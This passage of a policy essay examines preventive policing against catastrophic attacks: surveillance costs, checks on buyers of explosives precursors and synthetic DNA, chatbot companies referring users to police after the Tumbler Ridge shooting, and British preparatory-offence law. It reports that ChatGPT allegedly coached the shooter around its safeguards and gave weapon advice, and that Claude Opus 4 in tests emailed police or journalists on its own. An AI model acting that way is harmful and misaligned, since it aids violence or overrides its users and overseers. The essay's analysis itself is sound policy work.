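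Interception also takes time. If a review takes ten minutes and the police need another ten to arrive, they can stop only attacks that become recognisable at least 20 minutes in advance. Growing a pathogen takes far longer than that, but assembling the glass, metal and battery of the "easy nukes" scenario might not. Operators could shorten the delay by letting software send the police or a drone without an officer's review, but then every false alarm would lead to an intervention.

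Tags would also break. A tag that worked 99 per cent of the time would leave its wearer unwatched for more than three days a year, and an attacker could choose when those gaps occurred. Officers could treat every failure as an alarm, but one failure per person per year would double their workload.

Some of the staff might themselves be willing to misuse dangerous technology. If one person in a million were willing, a staff of 750,000 would on average include fewer than one. An ordinary officer could do little to help an accomplice if the system assigned feeds at random, because the chance of receiving the accomplice's feed on a given day would be about one in 450,000. Engineers and administrators are much more dangerous, because one of them might be able to make the software ignore a person altogether. Hackers who gained the same access could do this too. The original design guards against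 abuse by supervising the officers, but that supervision does not cover engineers, administrators or hackers, and it would not stop a government that turned the system against its opponents.

Finally, some countries may refuse to take part. In the most demanding of the earlier examples, leaving about 42,000 people unwatched, roughly the population of Liechtenstein, was enough to raise the risk per century above 10 per cent. Bostrom compares non-participating states to failed states that shelter pirates and terrorists, and concludes that some threats would require both preventive policing and a global authority able to impose it.

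Even states that joined would probably want exemptions for their spies, soldiers and weapons scientists, whose work is secret. But some of these people are among those best able to carry out an attack. The FBI concluded, for example, that a scientist at a US Army biodefense lab mailed the 2001 anthrax letters.

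## Checks on buyers of dangerous materials

The High-tech Panopticon watches everybody to find the few people preparing an attack. A state can instead watch the few goods and services that an attack requires, and check only the people who try to buy them.

To check buyers, officials first draw up a list of dangerous items. Sellers verify the identity of anyone who orders a listed item and consider whether the customer has a plausible use for it in that quantity. They report suspicious orders to the authorities, and the police follow up.

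The last two steps matter because a refused customer can go to another seller. If each seller independently catches 95 per cent of dangerous orders but only refuses them, an attacker who tries five sellers has a 23 per cent chance of getting the goods (1 − 0.95⁵). If the first refusal also leads police to stop the attacker, the chance falls to 5 per cent.

### Explosives precursors

Many terrorists make explosives at home from chemicals, known as precursors, that also have ordinary uses. The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists five terrorist attacks with these explosives, from Paris in 2015 to Lyon in 2019.

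The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) bars the general public from buying the most dangerous precursors above set concentrations, unless their country chooses to issue licences. It has applied since 1 February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148*. At least 17 European countries have a ban and at least eight have a licensing system, though Portugal's covers only one substance. Before granting a licence, officials consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, could use something safer, has a criminal record and can store it securely.

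Farmers and other professional users don't need a licence, but they have to show identification and say what they will use the chemical for. Sellers keep this information for 18 months. A second group of precursors remains on open sale. For both groups, shops and online marketplaces must report a suspicious transaction to a national contact point within 24 hours of judging it suspicious.

No good public estimate exists of how many attacks these rules have prevented, partly because nobody can count the plotters who may have given up or switched to knives and vehicles. The Commission was evaluating the rules in 2025 and consulted the public that spring. All five attacks on its list came after an earlier EU regulation on the same subject, passed in 2013, so restricting sales did not keep the ingredients from everyone who wanted them.

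### Breivik's purchases

On 22 July 2011, Anders Breivik killed 77 people with a homemade bomb outside government offices in Oslo and then a shooting at a youth camp on the island of Utøya. By then, PST, Norway's police security service, had held a list with his name on it for more than seven months.

The list came out of Global Shield, a project in which customs services from over 70 countries tracked chemicals used in explosives. In November 2010, a Norwegian imported one of these chemicals from a Polish company. According to PST's *Evalueringsrapport* (2012), a customs official then searched a national register of foreign payments and found that 41 people had paid the same company that year. The register did not show what they had bought.

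Customs sent PST the list on 3 December. Three days later, customs forwarded a concern from the post office about small parcels from Poland that might contain ingredients for explosives. Norway's civil protection directorate had confirmed that the chemicals could be used to make explosives and recommended telling the police. It added that no Norwegian rule stopped private individuals from handling them.

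According to the official inquiry, 22. juli-kommisjonen (2012), PST's non-proliferation section then said that it dealt with exports, not imports, and managers debated whether a case about legal chemicals deserved priority. One officer had said since February that he was interested, but his manager did not approve until 28 April. The officer replied that he would be on leave for the next ten weeks. He had still not dealt with the documents when the bomb went off.

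The Norwegian commission called PST's handling of the tip blameworthy, but said it could not establish that PST could or should have found Breivik.

PST argues in its defence that nothing singled Breivik out. Its reviewers reconstructed what a search of police records would have shown in December 2010. About 20 of the 41 people appeared in them. Several owned many guns, and a 15-year-old had detonated a small explosive charge. Breivik had a fine for graffiti, a conviction for riding a moped while drunk and permits for two rifles. Anyone ranking the list by police record would have put him well below the top.

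The commission thought PST could have found much more by using other agencies' records. Customs data would have shown that he had imported a bulletproof vest and a weapon part. He also matched several warning signs on a list supplied by Global Shield: he had recently set up a company, the chemicals went to his home, and the company was a farming business although he lived in a city apartment building. But finding all this would have required PST to give the case high priority and customs to share information it normally had to keep confidential. The commission also could not work out why PST's review apparently gave so little weight to the second email.

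The list was very good by the standards of searches for plotters. One person in 41 was preparing a mass murder, compared with one in 1,000 of those flagged by the computer screening in the earlier example. Customs gave PST only about 70 names between October 2010 and May 2011, so a few officers could have spoken to all of them.

However, the list looks better in hindsight than it was. Customs services in dozens of countries were looking for similar purchases, and the Norwegian list is famous because Breivik was on it. The share of plotters among the people flagged across all those countries was presumably far lower. A visit might also have achieved nothing, since Breivik could have pointed to his farm to explain his purchases. PST doubted that a conversation with him would have led to further action, but the commission noted that PST had not considered whether the conversation might have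 changed his mind.

Norway has since banned sales of the most dangerous precursors to the public. Breivik's farming business might still have exempted him as a professional user, unless the seller had questioned its location in an apartment. The EU's 24-hour reporting deadline would not have helped much either, because it applies to sellers, not to the police who receive their reports.

### Synthetic DNA

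Biologists can order DNA online. A customer sends a company the genetic sequence as a file, and the company makes the DNA and mails it. Laboratories can join pieces of DNA into genes or even whole viral genomes, so biosecurity experts worry about who buys the DNA.

A careful company checks both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, staff ask who the customer is, where they work and why they need the material. Under British guidance, described in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, companies verify the customer's identity for every order and ask customers to update their details every 18 months. For sequences from some regulated organisms, they also ask for proof that the customer may legally have them.

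A company that sells synthetic DNA can more easily tell vaccine work from weapons work than a Panopticon camera can, because it sees the exact sequence and can call the customer's institution. But it would probably still approve an order from an attacker with a legitimate research job, such as the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters.

Screening has done badly in at least one important test. With the FBI's approval, Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and two colleagues ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. When they reported the result in 2024, screening in the United States was still largely voluntary. The test shows that voluntary promises were not enough, but it provides little evidence of how companies would perform under compulsory rules with regular inspections.

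In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues found that screening software missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. After the developers updated the software, it caught about 97 per cent of the versions judged most likely to work. The test took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

The update worked well, though the improvement may not last. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening could keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's hands for many years, but that advances in protein design will gradually make it less effective. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem with scientists from two large DNA makers in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*.

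The 2030 targets in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) are for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who picked a company at random would have a 72 per cent chance of failing. That would be enough in the earlier example with 100,000 able people, which required 58 per cent, but not in the example with a million, which required 96 per cent.

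An attacker who knew which companies did not screen could order from one of them instead of picking at random. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which companies might let an order through. Withholding this information makes public accountability harder, since customers and legislators have an interest in knowing which companies are careless.

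### The law in late 2026

The United States has just made its rules much stricter. A framework from April 2024 already required federally funded scientists to buy from companies that screen, but it relied heavily on the companies' own statements that they did so. In May 2025 a presidential order told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

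NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that under the new policy, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also run surprise tests like those that 36 companies failed. Scientists who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

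The policy's main weakness is that it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a lone actor is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may decide to screen everybody, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST may not get the funding its work depends on.

NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and both chambers have bills that would do so. The proposal has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, whose own services are another possible point of control, signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, as did leaders of American DNA makers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid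 Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA makers have a commercial motive as well as a public-spirited one, because companies that screen now compete with others that save money by not screening.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* notes that the European Union had no fully harmonised screening requirement in July 2026. *Closing the implementation gap* argues for one and links it to the EU Biotech Act, which aims in part to prevent misuse. National laws vary. France regulates synthetic DNA from dangerous microbes but has not told suppliers how to screen orders, according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*.

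The United Kingdom's main document is the guidance it published in October 2024. It covers companies that sell DNA, as well as customers, resellers and makers of DNA-printing machines, but it is not law.

### Where the checks fail

Checks on buyers can only work if a purchase stands out. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, governments seize batteries and window panes, but people have hidden some of the batteries, and pieces of glass remain scattered across the landscape. Real attackers also use everyday items that no list could sensibly include, such as the car in the Zhuhai attack and the kitchen knife in the Southport attack. The Southport attacker's order of castor beans and laboratory equipment might have caught a seller's attention, but only if the seller had been looking for that combination.

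A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no outside company sees the order. The new American policy requires such machines to refuse any job that approved screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. That seems sensible for new machines, but Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many already in laboratories, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to replace or buy back old machines but does not require it. Gronvall also points out that scientists can modify organisms in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA.

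A single country with lax rules can also make the checks fail. Breivik's supplier was in Poland and sold legally. An international technical standard for screening DNA orders has existed since 2024, but no country has to adopt it (*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*). Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that foreign companies may start screening to keep customers in the large American market. But a company that sells only at home has no such incentive, and one company that doesn't screen could be enough for an attacker.

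### Partial protection

Even with these gaps, checks on buyers have a great advantage over watching everyone because they affect so few people. The Norwegian list included about one resident in 120,000. The computer screening in the earlier example had to search everyone's records, and it flagged one in 1,000 innocent people. A false alarm over a purchase may also mean no more for the customer than a phone call and a late parcel.

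The Norwegian search was targeted, but it relied on data collected in bulk. The customs official found the 41 names in a register that also contained ordinary people's foreign payments. The register held an average of more than 70 transactions for each of the 41. When a narrow search relies on a bulk database, its effect on privacy depends on who else may search the database and for what.

Bostrom supports measures of this kind, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA and using licences to discourage amateur genetic engineering. He describes such steps as "partial protection against a limited set of possible black balls", but thinks general protection would require watching everyone in real time. A government can accept that these steps help without agreeing that it must watch everyone. The police do not have to perform nearly as well if few people are able to cause a catastrophe,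 and checks on explosives are useful against ordinary bombers even if the vulnerable world hypothesis is false.

If screening prevents the misuse of biology for many years before better protein design gradually makes it less effective, governments will have that time to prepare other defences. Gronvall considers screening necessary but would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate pandemics.

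## AI companies that report their users to the police

A chatbot company can often learn more about a person's motives than a DNA supplier can from an order, because people tell chatbots about grudges, fantasies and plans that they might not share with anyone they know. Lone actors often reveal their intentions to friends and relatives, so some will probably reveal them to a chatbot too. But to find them, a company has to scan everybody's conversations with software, which is bulk surveillance even if the company reports very few people.

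### From a flagged chat to a referral

OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that its staff review ChatGPT conversations in which someone seems to be planning to harm others and can report those conversations to the police, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process in more detail.

Software does the first screening, using classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories such as threats), language models that infer what a user means, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Trained reviewers then examine what the software flags, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, decide that the user broke the rules, or pass the case up for closer review.

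If the violation is serious enough, OpenAI closes the account, looks for the user's other accounts and tries to stop new ones. The user can appeal. Staff investigate a small share of cases more deeply. They rate the danger against set criteria and can consult mental health experts. Most bans do not lead to a referral, which is a report to the police about a particular user. OpenAI makes a referral when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

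Each step can miss a real attacker. If the software flagged 90 per cent of the attackers who discussed their plans with a chatbot, reviewers recognised 90 per cent of those flagged, investigators referred 90 per cent of those recognised to the police, and the police stopped 80 per cent of those referred, the process would stop about 58 per cent of the attackers who discussed their plans. It would not stop attackers who never mentioned their plans to a chatbot.

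Human review is also the slowest step. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up. One worker, Sarah, used to feel as though she read people's diaries for a living.

The number of reviewers a company needs depends on how often its software flags users. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. If the software flagged one user in 100,000 each week, reviewers would have 8,000 cases, which is full-time work for 100 people at half an hour per case. If it flagged one in 10,000, the work would take 1,000 people. A small team therefore has to set a high threshold for flags, skim the cases or let a queue build up. A warning that sits in a queue for a month may be useless.

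### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia (Associated Press, 2026). Five of the dead were pupils aged 12 or 13 at the local secondary school. She also wounded about two dozen people.

OpenAI's software had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a complaint described by Michigan Public (2026). Human reviewers read the chats, and some of them wanted to warn the Canadian police. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that about a dozen employees took part in the debate. The company closed the account but did not call the police, which it later confirmed, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

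According to Futurism, the reviewers were convinced that the user posed a credible and imminent threat. But 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that from what the company could see at the time, it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

If "imminent" means within days, OpenAI may have been right, since the attack was eight months away. That is a good reason to doubt the rule. Imminence is a sensible test for whether to send officers to somebody's door tonight, but a poor one for whether anyone should look into a person who writes about shooting people, because the police have months to prevent an attack that is months away.

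OpenAI gave another reason for caution in a statement to the Globe and Mail, saying that referring users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm that represents victims' families, includes the statement. The concern is reasonable in general, but it is less persuasive in a case where several of the company's own reviewers had read the messages and wanted to call the police.

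The ban may have been the worst available response. It showed the user that OpenAI had noticed her, stopped the company from seeing what she did on that account, and alerted nobody else. She then used a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning offenders missed. The company found it only after her name became public. Like the agencies that dealt with the Southport attacker, OpenAI handled its own part of the problem and then took no further action.

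O'Leary promised four changes:

- OpenAI would keep revising its criteria for referrals, with advice from the Canadian government.
- It would set up a direct contact with the Canadian police.
- ChatGPT would send people in distress to help in their own area.
- The company would get better at catching banned users who return, and would periodically check the thresholds at which its software flags violence.

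She also said that OpenAI had loosened its criteria "several months" before the letter. Users no longer had to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack to be referred, and staff would have referred this account under the new criteria. So OpenAI seems to have adopted a rule that covered this user before her attack, or soon after it. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts closed under the old rule. Such a review would have taken fairly little work, because human reviewers had already picked out the worst cases, and it might have alerted the police to this one in time.

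### What the lawsuits have brought out

Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the authorities. A week later, seven families sued him and the company, Clare Duffy reported in *Families of Tumbler Ridge shooting victims sue OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The parents of one wounded girl had already filed a civil suit in March. Survivors filed 30 more suits in early September, according to The New York Times (2026).

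The families' claims against OpenAI include negligence, product liability and wrongful death, according to Newsday. In the negligence claim, they say OpenAI failed to warn the police despite knowing enough to do so. CBS News reports that they accuse the company of staying silent after a "contentious internal debate" to protect its reputation. OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards. In the product liability claim, the families blame ChatGPT itself for contributing to the attack.

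Evidence for the second claim has grown since the summer. In September, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had told the shooter how to get around its safeguards. The Canadian government said the report raised "serious questions" (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, 2026). In November, another media report alleged that the chatbot had given advice about weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies (Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). OpenAI lost a bid to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). In December, court filings revealed more of the conversations (The Canadian Press, *Here's what to know about revelations in latest Tumbler Ridge court documents*, 2026).

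Of the two claims, only the negligence claim supports referring more users to the police. If the chatbot helped the shooter, the obvious fix is to make it refuse, which requires no report to anyone.

The negligence claim also depends on what the police would have done. They would have received months-old messages about violent scenarios, with no date and perhaps no target. If they had visited, they might have found weapons or a worried relative, or they might have had a polite conversation at the door and left. Even a small chance of preventing eight deaths would have justified the visit.

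But OpenAI has to apply the same rule to everyone who writes similar things, and most of them will never hurt anybody. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose that one such user in 1,000 goes on to attack, and that a police visit stops one attacker in five. The police would then make 5,000 visits for each attack they prevented. That might still be worth it if the visits are brief and kind, but not if officers arrive with guns drawn.

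### Two hundred referrals

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said in an update on violence prevention that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. At that pace it would make about 800 a year, or one for every million weekly users if it still has 800 million.

That number of referrals is tiny by most standards. The world's homicide rate is roughly five per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's users killed at half that rate, they would kill 20,000 people a year, 25 times the number of referrals. Most killers presumably never discuss their plans with a chatbot, and many killings are not planned.

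OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives other figures for comparison, all for January to June 2026.

| Type of disclosure | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals over possible violence | July–September | More than 200 |
| Reports of suspected child sexual exploitation | January–June | 126,597 |
| Government requests for data other than the content of chats | January–June | 620 |
| Government requests for content | January–June | 146 |
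| Emergency requests from governments | January–June | 28 |

OpenAI reports suspected child exploitation about 300 times as often as it refers users over violence. American law requires the child exploitation reports, and hash-matching can identify a known illegal image almost automatically, whereas assessing a threat takes judgement. OpenAI also appears to start far more urgent cases than governments do, since it made over 200 referrals in three months and received only 28 emergency requests from governments in six months.

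The count does not show whether the referrals were right. If one user in a million planned serious violence each year, there would be about 800 such users, the same as the yearly number of referrals, but OpenAI might have found all of them or none. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the company left out: which countries and agencies received the referrals, how many concerned a specific victim, how many led to arrests or charges, and how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without figures from an earlier quarter, readers cannot tell whether Tumbler Ridge made OpenAI quicker to call the police.

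OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt "violent plots" and linked to two news stories. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The Brazilian authorities accused the farmer of having planned, in two months of chats, to murder his son, who was eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody, and for now a court has ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son.

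If the accusation is true, the referral may have saved a child's life. The man's lawyer denies the accusation and complains that investigators received only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The complaint is serious because a sentence about killing someone reads differently if the chatbot had just suggested writing a crime story, or had been encouraging the user. A company that refers a user has an interest in leaving out its chatbot's replies, and the police should insist on seeing them.

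OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report early in 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and another every six months. It has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to particular figures. It would be especially useful to report the share of referrals in which the police found independent evidence of a plan, such as a weapon or a list of victims, and the number of known attackers who had used ChatGPT but whom the company did not refer. OpenAI can count those attackers by searching for an attacker's accounts once the name is public, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

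OpenAI is also adding responses that do not involve the police. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this keeps happening. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it shuts their child's account over violence. Parents know far more about their teenager than a reviewer does, and a mistaken alert does less damage than a mistaken police visit. However, relying on parental alerts alone would be risky, since the Southport attacker's parents saw his weapons and told nobody.

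### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has reserved the right in its privacy policy to disclose a user's data when it thinks this is necessary to protect somebody's health or safety. Its best-known reports to the authorities concern hacking. In November 2025 the company announced that it had caught hackers using Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and that it believed the Chinese state was sponsoring them. The hackers succeeded in only a few cases. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, closed the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

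The hackers' case is much easier to judge than Tumbler Ridge because they were using Claude to commit the crime, so Anthropic's records contained the offence itself. A reviewer who reads a violent fantasy has to guess what the writer will do elsewhere months later. The same difference would apply to weapons of mass destruction. Asking for help at each stage of making a pathogen is evidence of preparation in a way that merely saying humanity deserves to die is not.

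Claude has also tried to report people itself, though only in tests. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic found that the model sometimes emailed the police or journalists if testers gave it email access, evidence of serious wrongdoing and instructions to act boldly. Anthropic presented this as a risk. An AI model that could call the police unprompted would avoid the wait for human review, but no reviewer would be there to catch mistakes, such as reporting a novelist for questions about a plot.

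### Whether the law should require referrals

OpenAI was probably free to call the police in June 2025 if it believed there was an emergency. American law allows email and storage companies to hand over messages when they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Canadian privacy law has a similar exception. These exceptions may help explain why companies use words like "imminent". It is harder to say whether a company should be required to call.

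The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities promptly when they learn of something that suggests a crime threatening someone's life or safety. Its drafters had social media and file storage in mind, and lawyers have disputed how far it covers chatbots. Canada has since faced the same issue with the government's Bill C-34 of June 2026, to which the law professor Michael Geist has objected.

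The best argument for a legal duty to report is that companies have a conflict of interest. A referral can bring bad publicity, upset customers and expose what the chatbot wrote. Staying silent usually does the company no harm, because most people who write alarming things do not attack anyone. A duty would take the decision away from executives with a product to protect. It would also hold every company to the same standard, so a firm that reports dangerous users would not lose customers to one that promises never to.

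Supporters can add that the voluntary system failed in exactly the case it was meant for. The software worked and at least some of the reviewers judged correctly, but the final decision on whether to report the user was wrong.

A legal duty to report users could easily make things worse. If the law punishes a company for missing an attacker but never for reporting an innocent person, the company's safest policy is to report everyone who looks at all suspicious. If OpenAI referred one user in 10,000 each year instead of one in a million, the police would receive 80,000 reports instead of 800, and nearly all the extra ones would be false alarms because attackers are so rare. Similarly, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that American police were struggling to work out which of the many reports of child exploitation they received deserved attention, partly because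 companies often left out important details.

The lawsuits already create some of this pressure. A company facing more than 37 of them has a strong reason to refer doubtful cases to the police, whatever Parliament or Congress decides.

American law on child exploitation requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to search for it. Applied to violence, that rule would give companies a reason to switch off their classifiers, since they cannot report chats that nobody has flagged. If the law instead required companies to search, the state would be ordering private firms to read everyone's conversations. In the United States, this could make the companies agents of the government and subject their searches to the constitutional limits on police searches.

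A narrower duty to report seems easier to defend. It could apply once a trained reviewer has read a conversation and concluded that the user is likely to seriously hurt someone, even if the attack doesn't seem imminent. The law would have to specify whose conclusion counts. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers reportedly thought the police should know, but the company decided otherwise, so a duty that depended on the company's conclusion would not have required a report.

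Companies could report threats of violence to a clearing house instead of directly to the police. They already send reports of child exploitation to a national clearing house, which sorts them before passing them on. A similar body for threats could employ people trained to assess them and combine several companies' reports about the same person. It could also tell each company which of its referrals turned out to be right, since a company can now guess wrongly for years without finding out.

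### Users who stop confiding and users who leave

Millions of people a week send ChatGPT messages that suggest emotional dependence or plans for self-harm, according to OpenAI figures cited in Platformer's *OpenAI wants to moderate your content*. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. But people are often suicidal and angry with someone else at the same time, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter apparently was. If two million people sent such messages each week and one in 1,000 of them also wrote about hurting another person, reviewers would see 26,000 such cases a quarter, about 130 times the number of referrals OpenAI now makes.

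Some users may stop talking to a chatbot if they think it could send the police. Smith (2025) reported that Altman has argued that conversations with an AI should have the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist. But therapists in many American states have to act when a patient threatens somebody, so the comparison does not rule out reporting.

The duty to report threats goes back to the killing of Tatiana Tarasoff, a student in California, in 1969. Her killer had told a university therapist about his intentions. The therapist informed the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go, and nobody warned her. In 1976 the state's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. The case is now the standard precedent for a duty to report, although the therapist's report to the police did not save Tarasoff.

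Many other states adopted similar rules at different times, which allowed the economist Griffin Edwards to compare them. In a 2014 study, he estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by about 5 per cent. He attributed the increase to patients keeping quiet or avoiding treatment, and to therapists avoiding dangerous patients. The estimate may partly reflect other differences between states. It also may not apply to chatbots, since a chatbot, unlike a therapist, may do an angry user no good or even encourage him. Still, this is some of the only evidence on what happens when a confidant has to report threats, and it suggests that the harm can outweigh the benefit.

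Other users will switch to AI models that anyone with a good enough computer can download and run at home, where no company sees the conversation or can be required to report it. The patient, technically skilled plotters who would be most dangerous with a weapon of mass destruction are the most likely to switch. People who write on impulse will mostly stay. The Tumbler Ridge shooter went back to the same company after losing her account.

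Chatbot referrals are therefore better suited to preventing school shootings than the catastrophes that worry Bostrom. They would help against a more capable attacker mainly if the models companies run on their own servers were much better at weapons work than downloadable ones, because an attacker who needed the better model would have to make requests the company could see. That advantage lasts only until someone releases an equally capable model for download.

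## What the law lets police do before a crime

When police receive a warning about a possible attacker, their mildest response is to visit the person. In most democracies, they need no special power to knock on the door and ask questions, and the person can refuse to answer. Anything harsher requires a legal basis, more evidence and often a judge's approval.

Britain has unusually wide powers to act before an attack, most of them in its terrorism law. In *Independent Review on Classification of Extreme Violence Used in Southport Attack*, Jonathan Hall (2025), the lawyer who reviews that law for the government, explains that the true purpose of the legal definition of terrorism is to make these early powers available. The definition matters much less after a killing, because prosecutors charge terrorists with murder like anyone else.

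### Restrictions and searches

The home secretary can restrict a suspect without a criminal trial by imposing a terrorism prevention and investigation measure. She must reasonably believe that the person has been involved in terrorism, and except in urgent cases she needs the High Court's permission first. The measure can require the person to move to another town, stay indoors overnight, wear an electronic tag, give up phones and computers, and get approval before taking a job or a course. It can last up to five years, and breaching it is a crime. The government can keep some evidence secret from the suspect, which makes it harder for the suspect to answer.

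Britain usually has only a handful of these orders in force, and a determined person can evade them. Ibrahim Magag got into a taxi in December 2012 and disappeared. The next year Mohammed Ahmed Mohamed escaped from a London mosque disguised in a burka. An order would probably work better against someone who needs a laboratory than against someone who needs a knife, because the police could warn the few places that have the right equipment.

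Searching a home normally requires evidence of a crime. In the United States, a magistrate may issue a warrant only on "probable cause", which the Supreme Court describes as a "fair probability" that the search will turn up contraband or evidence of a crime. Judges refuse to put a number on that probability. But the one in 1,000 chance that a flagged person was a plotter, in the earlier example of screening a whole country, is surely too low. Even the 9 per cent chance after a human review would probably not be enough.

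Probable cause must also concern something that is already a crime. If buying equipment for an attack is legal, police cannot get a warrant to look for evidence of the purchase. A legislature that makes preparation a crime therefore lets police both search and arrest earlier.

### Crimes of preparation

Under ordinary English law, someone planning a crime becomes criminally liable only at a late stage. A criminal attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". In 1996 the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction of a man who had gone into a school with a knife, rope and tape. He had not yet approached any pupil, so he had only prepared to seize one. Conspiracy requires an agreement with somebody else, so a person acting alone cannot commit it.

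Section 5 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* closes this gap for terrorism. A person who intends to commit an act of terrorism and "engages in any conduct in preparation" for it can go to prison for life. The plan does not have to be specific. According to the government's explanatory notes, the offence covers someone who has the necessary intention and possesses items that could be used for terrorism, "even if not immediately". Lowe's *Preparation of Terrorist Acts Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006* points out that investigators can therefore consider an arrest while a suspect is still preparing. Police may hold a terrorism suspect for up to 14 days without charge, but they need a judge's approval after the first two.

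Other offences require less proof of what the person meant to do. The CPS, the public prosecutor in England and Wales, includes possessing an article for terrorist purposes in its published list of offences. Prosecutors need only show circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion of such a purpose, and the defendant then has to raise a credible innocent explanation.

Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist without a reasonable excuse. The offence carries up to 15 years in prison, and prosecutors do not have to show any terrorist purpose. In a 2009 House of Lords case, a mentally ill prisoner had collected bomb-making material and said he wanted to annoy the guards. The judges ruled that this was not a reasonable excuse. They also limited the offence to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so a train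 timetable does not count even though a bomber might use one.

The Southport attacker pleaded guilty to a section 58 offence over his al-Qaeda manual, although prosecutors found no evidence that he wanted to advance a cause. Section 5 would not have covered his plans, because terrorism in British law means violence or threats meant to advance a "political, religious, racial or ideological cause". Hall reads this as excluding violence for its own sake, since the cause has to be something other than the violence. Oddly, the definition therefore covers only some of the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. It includes a man who prepares a plague to bring down industrial society but not one who does so just to see what happens.

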